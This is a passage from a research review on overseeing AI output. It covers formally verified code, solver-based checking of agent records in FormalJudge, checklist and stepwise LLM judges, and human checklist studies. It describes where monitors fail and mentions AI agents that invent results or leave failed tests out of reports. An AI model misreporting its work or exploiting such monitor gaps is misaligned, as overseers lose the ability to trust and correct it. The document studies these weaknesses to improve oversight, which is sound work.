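Theorem's *lf-lean* takes this approach further for translations of formal mathematics from Rocq to Lean. People define a specification generator once, and it produces the specification for every item that an AI system translates, so the human work stays the same however many translations follow. Reviewers can concentrate on the generator, since a flaw in it could weaken every specification it produces.

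### Where verified systems still fail

A formal proof about a program applies to a formal description of that program. If an AI model writes the description by reading the code, the description may not match the code. Tolmach and Klaus report that when researchers asked Claude for a formal description of part of etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data in agreement, Claude returned essentially the appendix of the paper that introduced the underlying method. The description passed every check but had little to do with etcd. In another case, the description of a voting procedure kept old votes that the real program overwrites. Across leading models, descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for agreement with the code.

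A designer can catch some of these errors by running the description and the real program on the same inputs and comparing the results. A stronger remedy is to write the proof about the compiled program, the instructions that the processor runs. This removes the need to trust the compiler, which produces those instructions from source code. Anthropic wrote such a proof for RISC-V processors, and *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a similar one for x86, which is harder to model but much more widely used. The formal models of the processor and the operating system still have to be accurate.

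Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, and proved properties of it in Lean. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, presented it as proved correct for every possible input. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. That theorem would also hold for a program that simply returned its input unchanged, so lean-zip needs further theorems about the compression format.

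*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent tried to break lean-zip. The experimenter had removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not know the code was verified. After more than 105 million test runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the verified code, but it had found two bugs outside that code.

One bug was in the part that reads archive files, which nobody had verified. A 156-byte file could be labeled as containing several exabytes of data, and the program would crash trying to reserve the memory. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses and that every Lean proof about a running program assumes is correct. The runtime adds 24 bytes to each memory request. If the request is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number the computer can hold there, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then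 reserves 23 bytes and lets the program read far more data than that into them.

Earlier tests of CompCert, a verified C compiler, had a similar result. The article on lean-zip cites a 2011 study in which a test generator called Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation stages but found some in its unverified front end. In both projects, the proofs eliminated the errors they covered, so an overseer's time is best spent checking the parts the proofs left out.

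Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties proved. When proofs took years, readers could assume that experts had not spent them on something trivial, and other researchers reviewed the work and built on it. Keles guesses that AI has increased the volume of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, far beyond what researchers can review. He wants every claim of verification to list what the proof covers and what the reader has to take on trust.

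### Checking an agent's actions with a solver

AI agents mostly do everyday tasks, such as booking trips, ordering food and writing reports, rather than mathematics or low-level code. They follow instructions in ordinary language. In *FORMALJUDGE*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) try to bring some of the reliability of formal proof to this kind of work. In their system, FormalJudge, a language model breaks the instructions into small factual questions about what the agent did. The system reads some answers directly from structured records, such as a price field, and gets the rest from the model. The model also writes the rules that combine the answers, and a solver called Z3 checks whether the answers satisfy those rules.

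In their example, a user asks an agent to book a trip to Paris for at most $800 and adds that, if the agent books a flight, the hotel stay must start on the day it lands. The agent books a $450 flight that leaves New York on 15 March and lands on 16 March, and a $300 hotel stay that starts on 15 March.

| Rule as the solver receives it | Facts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost ≤ budget | $750 and $800 | pass |
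| If there is a flight, hotel start ≥ arrival | 15 March and 16 March | fail |

The trip is within budget, but the user would pay for a hotel room while still on the plane. The solver will always detect this one-day mismatch, but a judge who reads the whole record and gives one verdict could easily miss it.

The example also contains a specification error that Zhou and colleagues do not mention. The user wanted the hotel stay to start on the arrival day, but the formula only requires it to start no earlier than that day. A booking from 20 March would pass, leaving the traveller without a hotel for the first four nights. The solver would evaluate the formula correctly, and an overseer who saw only the verdict would have no reason to doubt it.

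Zhou and colleagues compared FormalJudge with an ordinary judge, a model that reads the record and gives a verdict. Both used Claude Opus 4.5 and judged records from seven agents. The ranges show the lowest and highest accuracy across those agents.

| Benchmark | What the judge looks for | Ordinary judge | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | Harmful actions | 53–72% | 72–84% |
| VitaBench | Breaches of the user's requirements | 59–74% | 64–82% |
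| Deceivers | Invented results | 61–71% | 90–97% |

The deception results held up with weaker overseers. Zhou and colleagues had four Qwen models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, judge agents built on the same models. Ordinary judges were right 78% to 85% of the time about the smallest agents but only 62% to 71% of the time about the largest. FormalJudge's accuracy stayed between 91% and 96%, even when the smallest model judged the largest.

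That is a large improvement, but an error rate of 4% to 9% is still high for routine monitoring. Half of the records in this test were deceptive. If only one in a hundred were, most flags would probably be false alarms. On the other two benchmarks, FormalJudge misclassified between a sixth and a third of the records.

The accuracy figures also depend on what counts as a right answer. Zhou and colleagues used the majority vote of three models, each of which judged every record three times. One of the three was Claude Opus 4.5, the judge in the table above. The figures therefore measure agreement with a panel of models, which may share mistakes with each other and with the judge.

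Zhou and colleagues trace most of FormalJudge's remaining errors to its language models, which split the user's intent into rules and extract facts from the record. The solver handles the logic without error, but it can't detect a missing rule or a wrong fact. Simple omissions, such as failing to report an error, were harder to detect than elaborate deceptions, because those leave more traces in the record.

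It is less clear how much the formal proof contributes. Zhou and colleagues also tested a judge that could write and run ordinary Python programs, and it did worse than FormalJudge on every benchmark. They explain that a program tests only particular cases, while a proof covers all of them. But a record of one trip is a particular case, so once the system has extracted the two dates, comparing them in Python gives the same answer as proving the comparison with Z3. Some of FormalJudge's advantage may come from asking small, well-chosen questions and limiting what the model reads for each one. Giving both judges the same facts and rules would help settle this.

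### Harms that are hard to put into a formula

Researchers disagree about how much of an overseer's work proofs could eventually replace. Zhou and colleagues see formal verification as a way to avoid relying on fallible judges, and Kleppmann would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it. Keles is also optimistic about proofs, but he thinks they become less useful as software gets closer to its users. He compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can define precisely what an engine should do, but a good seat depends on guidelines, customers' demands and taste. He thinks particular properties of a user interface can be proved, but that trying to prove the whole interface correct is hopeless.

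Checking for physical harm also requires establishing facts. One of FormalJudge's rules for food orders forbids meals that contain an allergen the user has to avoid. The formula for this rule is a single fact with "not" in front of it, so the solver contributes almost nothing. Whether the meal contains peanuts depends on the kitchen, and the agent's record shows only what the menu lists. A more detailed formal model could include suppliers and kitchen procedures, but someone would then have to check that the model matched the kitchen.

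With social harms, people may not agree on which rule to check. A designer trying to stop a sales agent from misleading customers could require every price it quotes to match the price list. A solver can check that requirement, but the agent could quote every price correctly and still persuade someone to buy a product they don't need. Proofs are more useful for limiting what an agent can do than for showing that the results will be harmless. For example, a designer might prove that the agent's payment software never sends more than $500 without a person's approval. If the real payment system matched the formal model, that limit would hold whatever the agent tried to do. The proof would not show that a $400 purchase was a good idea.

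Keles points out that people can often check evidence of a fault more easily than a proof that there are none. A proof of correctness covers every case, so a mistake in a definition, a model or the proof assistant can undermine all of it. A bug report needs only one input that makes the program fail, and anyone can run that input to see the failure. An overseer who can't tell whether a specification is complete can still ask a second AI system for an input that satisfies the specification but produces a result nobody wants, such as the hotel booking from 20 March.

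## Do checklists make weaker models reliable judges?

A solver can only check what someone has turned into a formula, and most AI output is never turned into one. People usually ask another model for an automatic verdict on a summary, a medical answer or a research plan. A holistic judge gives one overall verdict or score. A checklist judge answers a list of narrow questions about the text, and a fixed rule turns its answers into a verdict. If the questions are easy enough, a model that could not judge the whole text might still answer each of them reliably.

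### Writing, answering and combining the questions

People, models or both can write the questions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that physicians wrote 48,562 yes-or-no criteria for HealthBench, a test of how models handle medical conversations. In *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), people chose the qualities to judge, split each quality into parts and wrote a first question for each part, such as whether every word is spelled correctly. GPT-4o then added variations and more specific questions, and removed those that overlapped or did not fit. When models also chose the parts, they often mixed up qualities such as coherence and fluency.

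A strong model can also write a separate checklist for each task. In *RocketEval* (Wei, Wen and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote five to ten questions per task, which a small judge could then use on any number of responses. One example task is to find the date of the 15th day after Christmas in 2024. GPT-4o's questions include whether the response contains "Jan 9 2025", so the small judge only has to look for that date instead of working it out. But if GPT-4o had miscounted, the small judge would have rejected every correct response.

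A yes-or-no question can be hard to answer. One question in *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) asks a judge with 4 billion parameters whether every factual claim, calculation and reasoning step in a response is correct, which takes as much work as judging the accuracy of the whole response. *DecomposeRL* (2026) uses a model to screen for such questions. Among other criteria, each question must be about exactly one thing and can't use "and" or "or" to join separate matters. Wording also needs testing, because *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (Huang, 2026) traces models' bias on yes-or-no questions to how the question is phrased and which answer comes first.

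The designer also has to choose a rule for combining the answers. Suppose that an AI-written financial report passes nine checks and fails the tenth, which is whether its figures match their sources. *FinFIRST* (2026), a test of AI agents that search for financial information, reports results under three rules, which would treat this report very differently:

| Rule | Result for the report |
|---|---|
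| Share of checks passed | 90% |
| Weighted share, with 40 of 100 points for the figures | 60% |
| Every check must pass | fail |

*From Structure to Validity* (2026) uses a softer version of the strict rule, which keeps the total close to the lowest score on any criterion. CheckEval uses the plain share of checks passed, which is reasonable for comparing the quality of summaries. But an overseer who has to accept or reject the report could pass a faulty one by using the plain share. The strict rule avoids that, but it rejects more sound reports as the list grows, as it did for the conference organiser.

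### Small judges

Lee, Kim and colleagues tested CheckEval with 12 judge models on summaries and conversational replies. They compared it with G-Eval, in which the judge reasons about a quality such as fluency and then gives it a single score. The table shows the correlation between each method's scores and human ratings, averaged over the three models in each group. A correlation of 1 would mean the judge ranked the texts exactly as people did.

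| Judges | Summaries, G-Eval | Summaries, CheckEval | Conversation, G-Eval | Conversation, CheckEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (7–9 billion parameters) | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Medium (22–32 billion) | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Large (70–123 billion) | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 models | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

Checklists helped every group on average, but the small models with a checklist still did worse than the large models without one. The effect also varied by model. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 0.11 to 0.46 on conversation, while Mistral Small fell from 0.58 to 0.47. On summaries, Gemma 2 9B did better with a method that has the judge explain itself before scoring (0.49) than with the checklist (0.43).

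Checklists also raised the average agreement between judge models by 0.45. Lee, Kim and colleagues consider this more important than the closer match with people's judgments. But agreement is less useful for oversight than it seems, because models can agree on a wrong answer.

Wei and colleagues studied why small models judge badly. They had each model compare pairs of responses in three ways: by scoring them directly, by writing its own analysis first, and by reading GPT-4o's analysis first. The table shows how often each model agreed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about which response was better.

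| What the judge did | Qwen2-1.5B | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored directly | 40.6% | 42.8% | 61.5% |
| Wrote its own analysis first | 36.4% | 45.3% | 62.3% |
| Read GPT-4o's analysis first | 58.2% | 60.3% | 62.9% |

GPT-4o agreed with Claude 60.7% of the time, and even the smallest model came close to that rate when given GPT-4o's analysis. The small models could turn a good analysis into a score but couldn't produce one themselves. Writing their own analysis helped them little and made the smallest one worse.

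Wei and colleagues found two reasons for this. The first was uncertainty. Qwen2-1.5B gave conflicting answers to more than half of the yes-or-no questions when asked each one three times. The second was a kind of position bias, in which a model's earlier answers influence its later ones. To test this, they filled in all the earlier answers on a checklist as "yes", then as "no", and compared the model's next answer in each case. The next answers differed more often when there were more earlier answers, and smaller models tended to be more easily swayed.

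RocketEval therefore asks each question separately, and records how likely the judge is to answer "yes" rather than just a yes or no. Lee, Kim and colleagues found no noticeable difference between asking questions together and separately, but they did not insert misleading earlier answers. Asking separately takes more computation, but it is safer for a very small judge.

With this method, Gemma-2-2B ranked a set of AI models in nearly the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.965, which is comparable to GPT-4o's at about 2% of the cost. But ranking models is much easier than deciding whether to accept a single response, because a model's rank depends on its average over many responses, where the judge's mistakes can cancel out. When the judge decides on responses one at a time, any mistake about a harmful response lets it through.

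A later experiment found that checklists can make weak judges worse. *SESSE* (Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef, 2026) had judges choose the better of two responses, collected their mistakes, and had each judge turn its mistakes into a reusable checklist of narrow questions. On 1,000 new pairs, Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 69.8% without the checklist to 66.3% with it, and Gemini Flash Lite's fell from 88.0% to 82.0%. These figures exclude pairs on which the checklist produced a tie, which for Qwen were 21% of pairs.

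Qwen's best accuracy was again 66.3% when Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote its questions. This seems to conflict with RocketEval's result, possibly because RocketEval's questions are specific to a task and can contain the answer. SESSE's questions are general enough to reuse, so the judge still has to work out which response is right. A checklist may help a weak judge mostly by passing on knowledge from a stronger model, in which case the judge is only as reliable as the model that wrote the list.

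### Stronger judges

SESSE made little difference to the strongest judge that Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef tested. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 93.3% with the narrow questions and 94.5% without, a gap that could be due to chance. Its accuracy changed more on some types of request. Explicit questions about refusal raised its accuracy from 75.9% to 91.5% on one set of harmful requests. Its accuracy fell by about a quarter on a set of harmless requests that only sound dangerous, because the system applied safety questions where they were not relevant. The method took about 282 model calls per pair instead of one when it used ten questions for each of up to 25 topics, although this judge needed only two questions per topic.

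*Ask, Don't Judge* (Cho, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) reports better results. In its framework, BinEval, a model lists the requirements in a task's instructions, turns each one into yes-or-no questions, and answers them independently. The score is the share of "yes" answers. According to NotesByLex's *Decomposing LLM Judge Scores Into Yes/No Questions*, BinEval with Claude had an average correlation of 0.563 with human ratings of summaries. On the same set of summaries, Lee, Kim and colleagues measured 0.51 for G-Eval with GPT-4 Turbo. Some of that difference may come from the judge model rather than the questions, although BinEval also beat G-Eval when it ran on a weaker model.

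BinEval did best on factual consistency, where a judge can compare each claim with the source. It did worse than G-Eval on relevance, even after several rounds of revising the questions. Judging whether a summary covers what matters requires considering the whole source, and separate questions about details aren't enough. BinEval's scores were more spread out, which made it easier to tell borderline summaries from clearly bad ones.

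### Splitting the answer or the reference

A judge can work through the claims in an answer, or through a trusted record of what the answer should contain. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) tested how much this choice matters. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decided whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partly or not at all. A candidate that was correct but incomplete counted as partly supported.

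In one example, the candidate answer gives the date the 13th Amendment was ratified, while the reference answer also covers its passage by Congress. A judge that splits the candidate into claims finds one, confirms it and accepts the answer. If the judge splits the reference instead, it checks the candidate for both events and finds that one is missing. Splitting the candidate makes every omission an exposure failure, because the judge checks only the claims that are there.

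The table shows the results on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions whose full answers have several parts. In the second column, the judge gives an overall verdict using a short rubric that mentions completeness.

| Judge | Candidate split | Overall rubric | Reference split | Both split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 80.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% | 69.8% | 86.8% | 75.5% |

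Splitting the reference was 12.5 to 21.3 percentage points more accurate than the overall rubric and used 28% to 29% more tokens. Splitting the candidate was worse than not splitting anything. Half of the candidates were exact copies of the reference, and the judges nearly always accepted these. The other half were incomplete, and the gaps come from them. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of the incomplete answers when it split the candidate and 87% when it split the reference. In a smaller test, telling Opus 4.6 to consider completeness while it split the candidate made no difference.

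The weaker judges gained more from the reference split than the stronger ones did. Gemini Flash Lite was slightly more accurate with the reference split than Opus 4.6 was with the overall rubric.

The ranking of the methods changed on TruthfulQA, where the wrong candidates were common misconceptions. Splitting the candidate did at least as well as the overall rubric for every judge, and Gemini Flash Lite improved from 93.0% to 96.3%. A judge can find a false claim by reading the candidate. On QAMPARI, where answers are lists, judges using the overall rubric were already right more than 99% of the time, so splitting the reference could barely improve their accuracy.

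These results depend on treating an omission as a fault. Zhang made the incomplete ASQA answers by leaving out half of the reference's content. When Zhang labelled 60 candidates from the three datasets by hand, nine of the shortened answers seemed acceptable, because what they did say was correct. By those labels, splitting the candidate got one or two more answers right than the overall rubric did, and splitting the reference did worst. On 100 answers that models had written themselves, judges that split the reference accepted only 16% to 38%. Nobody checked whether the rejected answers were incomplete, so some rejections may have been mistaken.

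Omissions often matter in oversight. An agent's report could leave out a failed test even though every sentence in it is true. To catch this, the overseer has to check that each result in the test log appears in the report.

### Accounting for every step

A judge may have no reference answer to compare with, especially when the answer rests on a new argument. Saldivar and Slivinski's system, Theoria, instead has judges check the argument step by step. It represents the argument as before-and-after states. Each step has one of three types, and each type goes to a judge with its own instructions.

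| Type of step | What can justify it | What the judge does |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | A theorem, definition or law | Confirms that it exists, applies here and covers the whole change |
| Computation | Arithmetic, algebra or enumeration | Recomputes the result and looks for hidden assumptions |
| Given | A fact in the problem | Looks for the fact in the problem's text |

The justification has to account for every change between the two states. Suppose an argument goes from x² = 3x to x = 3 by dividing both sides by x. This is valid only if x is not zero, which neither the earlier state nor the justification establishes. The judge should therefore reject the step, which loses the solution x = 0. Someone reading the same argument as ordinary prose could easily accept it, because the assumption is unstated.

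Another judge compares the starting state with the problem to catch any assumptions built in from the outset. If a judge objects to a step, a filter decides whether the objection is merely pedantic. A single substantive objection blocks the solution. The system can try to repair the argument a limited number of times before it declines to certify the answer.

In the test with 95 planted errors, this format helped GPT-5.5 find hidden assumptions and invented citations, but not arithmetic mistakes, misapplied theorems or circular reasoning.

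| Planted error | Number | Caught step by step | Caught by overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden assumption | 32 | 90.6% | 62.5% |
| Invented citation | 20 | 100% | 90.0% |
| Arithmetic error | 20 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| Circular reasoning | 9 | 100% | 100% |
| All | 95 | 94.7% | 83.2% |

The stepwise method caught 12 errors that the overall verdict missed, and missed only one that the overall verdict caught. But nobody had designed the errors to fool these judges, so a system that was trying to fool them might get more errors past them.

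The advantage disappeared on real solutions. Theoria certified answers to 105 of 185 expert-level problems, and 96 of them (91.4%) matched the answer key. Saldivar and Slivinski also had two holistic judges, Claude Opus and GPT-5.5, rate their confidence in each answer. Of the 105 answers each judge was most confident about, 97 matched the key for one judge and 98 for the other. A panel of models later decided that only one of Theoria's nine mismatches was clearly Theoria's mistake, but the panel did not review the holistic judges' mismatches in the same way.

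Theoria also rejected many correct answers. It declined 80 problems, and the model that proposed the answers had been right on 58 of them. Those 58 made up more than a third of the model's right answers. Some kinds of reasoning were hard to fit into the format. In a separate test on graduate-level science questions, Theoria certified all seven answers in general physics but only seven of 22 in organic chemistry.

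The two kinds of judge may be more useful together, because they made different mistakes. Theoria or the Opus judge certified a wrong answer on fourteen problems, but both did so on only two of them. An overseer that accepted only answers certified by both would have accepted 77, of which 74 were right. The improvement from 91.4% to 96.1% depends on a handful of errors, and the overseer would have accepted fewer answers.

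A judge who checks steps one at a time cannot detect a fault that leaves every step acceptable, such as a misreading of the original problem or a term that gradually changes its meaning. For example, a report on a drug might use "effective" to mean lowering blood pressure at the start and preventing heart attacks by the end, without an obvious change at any single step. To notice the change, the judge would have to compare distant parts of the argument, which checking single steps does not involve.

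### When the answer comes with an account of the work

AI agents often describe how they reached a result and how carefully they checked it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that such accounts made five models less trusting as overseers. In each of 19 tasks, an assistant recommended a restaurant that had to meet several criteria, such as good food and a low price. The recommendation either met all of them or broke exactly one, and when it broke one, the overseer always had a customer review that revealed the problem. The researchers varied only the account of the work and the labels on the reviews. In the most elaborate account, the assistant claimed to have double-checked the criterion that the restaurant failed.

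The overseers caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations on average, whatever the account claimed. But three of the models rejected many more good recommendations when the account was elaborate:

| Overseer | Reviews unlabelled, no account | Reviews unlabelled, most elaborate account | Reviews labelled, no account | Reviews labelled, most elaborate account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
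| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

Labelling each review with the name of its restaurant prevented many of these false alarms. Without the labels, about 60% of the reasons the models gave for rejecting good work were that they couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Adding the labels eliminated that reason. In the remaining false alarms, the models often treated a criterion as broken because no review confirmed it. A longer account contains more claims, so a suspicious overseer may find more of them unconfirmed.

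The two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, were much less sensitive to the account, but they still rejected 22% and 26% of good recommendations when the reviews had no labels and there was no account. *Ask the Right Comparison* (Xu et al., 2026) reports a similar divide in bias towards longer answers. Cheap and mid-priced judges strongly favoured them, while the most capable judges showed little sign of this.

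A designer could remove the account before the overseer sees the work, or give it to a separate model to check. Asking the overseer how confident it is would not always help. Qwen's average reported confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected good work and 94.9 when it correctly accepted it. The experiment also does not show that overseers are safe from false reassurance in general, because they always had the evidence against a bad recommendation in front of them. An account could still hide a fault that the overseer would have to search for.

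### One flaw in a research design

Strong judges have more trouble when the evidence is visible but they have to decide how much it matters. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) planted one flaw in each of a set of experiment designs from published machine learning papers. For example, an altered design might use a measure that does not match the claim, or tune one method more than its rival. The designs were about 1,050 words long, and the typical edit changed 2% of the text. Models saw the original and altered versions side by side, in both orders, and had to pick the sounder one.

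Claude Opus 5 picked the original in both orders for 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs, and the older Opus 4.6 did so for 43%. Guessing would score 25%. The test is harder than a random sample of flaws would be, because the researchers removed pairs that several models had found easy. It is also somewhat noisy, since human reviewers' verdicts imply that only about 86% of the pairs have a real and consequential flaw.

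An overseer usually sees only one design. When the models scored each design separately, Opus 5 gave the original a higher score than the altered version 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Every model did worse this way than when it compared the two designs directly. Ebadian and colleagues tried giving the judges a rubric written for each item, but the judges still did worse than in direct comparison.

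The judges often noticed the flaw but chose the flawed design anyway. When Opus 4.6 chose correctly in only one of the two orders, its reasoning for the correct choice identified the planted flaw 92% of the time. The models tended to excuse a flaw because the design disclosed it, described it in precise detail or followed common practice. One model called a decision to exclude certain failures a red flag in one order and praised it in the other. A checklist that only made the flaw easier to see would not fix this, because the judges go wrong in how they weigh the flaws they find.

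More specific instructions did help. On 896 harder pairs of designs, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when told that one design contained a flaw, and better still when told the kind of flaw, such as leaked test data or an unfair comparison. Giving the models a separate review of each design, with its problems sorted by severity, also improved their choices, even without any hint that someone had planted a flaw.

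The test has only eight kinds of flaw, so a designer could turn them into a checklist with one question for each. But Ebadian and colleagues named only the kind that was present. A judge with the full checklist would also have to answer seven questions about flaws that the design doesn't have, and each could produce a false alarm.

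## Do checklists and smaller tasks make human overseers reliable?

People can use checklists too, and hospitals have tested one on far more cases than any experiment with AI judges. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team confirms aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Most are simple checks, such as whether someone has marked the surgical site or whether the count of needles and sponges is complete.

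### One checklist, two results

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients at eight hospitals around the world before and after surgical teams began using the checklist. The death rate fell by almost half. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) made the same kind of comparison at 101 hospitals and found no significant change in deaths or complications.

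| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or operations, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths, before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications, before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |
| How hospitals introduced it | Local leaders, staff training and visits from the researchers | Public reporting of checklist use, with no required team training |
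| Evidence that teams did the checks | Teams took all six measured safety steps for 34.2% of patients before and 56.7% after | Hospitals reported at least 98% compliance after June 2010 |

The Ontario study was large enough to detect a fall in deaths as large as the one at the eight hospitals. Its 95% confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, so the checklist may have had a small benefit there but almost certainly did not halve deaths.

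Ontario's hospitals had less room to improve. At the four hospitals in high-income countries that Haynes and colleagues studied, deaths fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be due to chance. Urbach and colleagues add, in a reply to their critics, *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), that several items, such as confirming the patient's identity, had been standard practice in North America for years. They also point out that halving deaths would exceed the combined effect of every item on the list.

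Haynes and colleagues could not tell exactly how the checklist worked, and it may have worked in more than one way. At one hospital, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical-site infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The checks themselves could easily explain that improvement. Another hospital took all six measured steps for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet its complication rate fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The pause for introductions and a briefing may have improved teamwork there, or staff may have worked more carefully because they knew they were part of a study.

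Neither study assigned the checklist to hospitals at random, so other changes over the same months could have affected both results.

### Ticking the box without doing the check

Many critics of the Ontario study blamed how hospitals had used the checklist. One objection, raised in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, was that hospitals had overstated their compliance. Several studies of operating rooms make this plausible. Most staff interviewed for *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* said that teams went through the list incompletely and inconsistently, and several said that people marked it as complete when it was not.

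*A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist in hospitals* describes a nurse in a low-income country who filled in the checklist during an operation, speaking only to one surgical resident, and quietly. Nurses there often ticked the boxes based on their own impression of what had happened. In the study's British hospitals, staff read the items aloud, but some colleagues were distracted or carried on with other work. *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard*, based on observations of 51 operations at a Canadian teaching hospital, found that the hospital's compliance reports came from a separate form, not the checklist itself.

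A reported compliance rate of 98% may therefore be a poor measure of how often anyone did the checks. The same could be true of a company's count of the AI outputs its reviewers have signed off. To find out whether the reviewers are checking the outputs, the company would have to plant known faults or watch the reviewers work.

Comparing cases where people completed the checklist with cases where they didn't can also mislead. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where teams completed the whole list for only 39% of operations. Those patients had 77% lower odds of dying than patients had before the checklist was introduced, while patients with a partly completed list did no better than before. But teams tend to skip the list in emergencies, when patients are already at greater risk. If AI reviewers skip checks on urgent or complicated work, a designer who compares checked with unchecked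 outputs will likewise overestimate the value of the checks.

In *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (1990), aviation researchers Asaf Degani and Earl Wiener recommended that pilots answer each checklist item with the actual setting, such as the angle of the wing flaps, instead of "set" or "checked", which are easier to say without looking. They also advised splitting long lists into short ones and putting the most critical items first, in case something interrupts the crew. They based these guidelines on observation, interviews and accident reports rather than controlled trials.

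An overseer's task could follow the same principle. The reviewer would type in the ledger's figure before seeing the AI's, rather than tick "the figure matches the ledger", and a program would compare the two figures.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

A surgical team using a checklist still sees the whole patient, but some proposals for AI oversight show each person only a small part of the case. Ought, the non-profit that studied factored cognition, tested this approach in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020).

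An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations from the review. Another expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely its claim was to be true given the evidence. The overall claim passed only if every step passed.

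Ought collected 2,722 judgements on 49 of these arguments, including shorter versions of each. Of the 49 claims, 24 were true and 25 false. The judges disagreed so much about individual steps that the results depended heavily on how Ought combined their estimates:

| A step passes if | Precision (accepted claims that were true) | Recall (true claims accepted) | Accuracy (verdicts that were right) |
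|---|---|---|---|
| Practically every judge puts it above 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| About three-quarters of judges put it above 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| At least half of the judges put it above 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time, and the last two rules were only slightly better. The first rule accepted one of the 25 false claims but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Ought chose it after seeing the data. It accepted only 11 claims, so accepting one more false claim would have lowered its precision to 0.83.

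Ought then examined nine false claims that passed under a rule like the second one. In eight of them, the judges overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims showed that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading, but not that the politics were the reason for the excitement. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert saw the gap but could respond only with quotations, and no quotation from a review can show that something is absent from it. Ought suggests letting the opposing expert write objections too.

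A careful judge could have noticed that gap, so missing it was an execution error. In other cases, the judge had no way to see the problem. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, but the evidence was scattered across the review, and the opposing expert had only 200 characters to quote it. Anyone who read the whole review could have worked out the characters' ages, so this was an exposure failure created by splitting the task.

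Some true claims failed for a similar reason. One film review spends a paragraph sympathetically describing the small humiliations that lead a woman called Ruth to snap. The whole paragraph makes it clear that the reviewer likes the film, but no single sentence praises it, so a judge who sees only a sentence or two has little reason to accept that the review is positive. The tone of a report or the overall balance of a risk assessment could be just as hard to judge from extracts.

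Ought acknowledges that many of the steps were not simple, because judges had to weigh fine points of wording. The experiment is therefore better evidence that short tasks can be difficult than that people fail at simple checks.

Splitting a task seems to work better when its parts have definite answers. In *Break It Down* (2015), Justin Cheng and colleagues had online workers do arithmetic, sorting and transcription as whole tasks or as a series of very small ones. The small tasks took longer in total but produced better work, and the workers seemed to cope better with interruptions. If someone adds a column of figures two at a time and gets every sum right, the total must be right, but correct judgements about separate quotations don't guarantee that a whole review is right.

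Time pressure makes mistakes much more likely, so splitting up an oversight task without allowing more time for it could cause more mistakes than it prevents.

### When people expect the AI to be right

The judges in Ought's experiment had no reason to favour either answer, but someone who checks an AI system's work usually knows its answer already and expects it to be right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied how this affects people's judgement.

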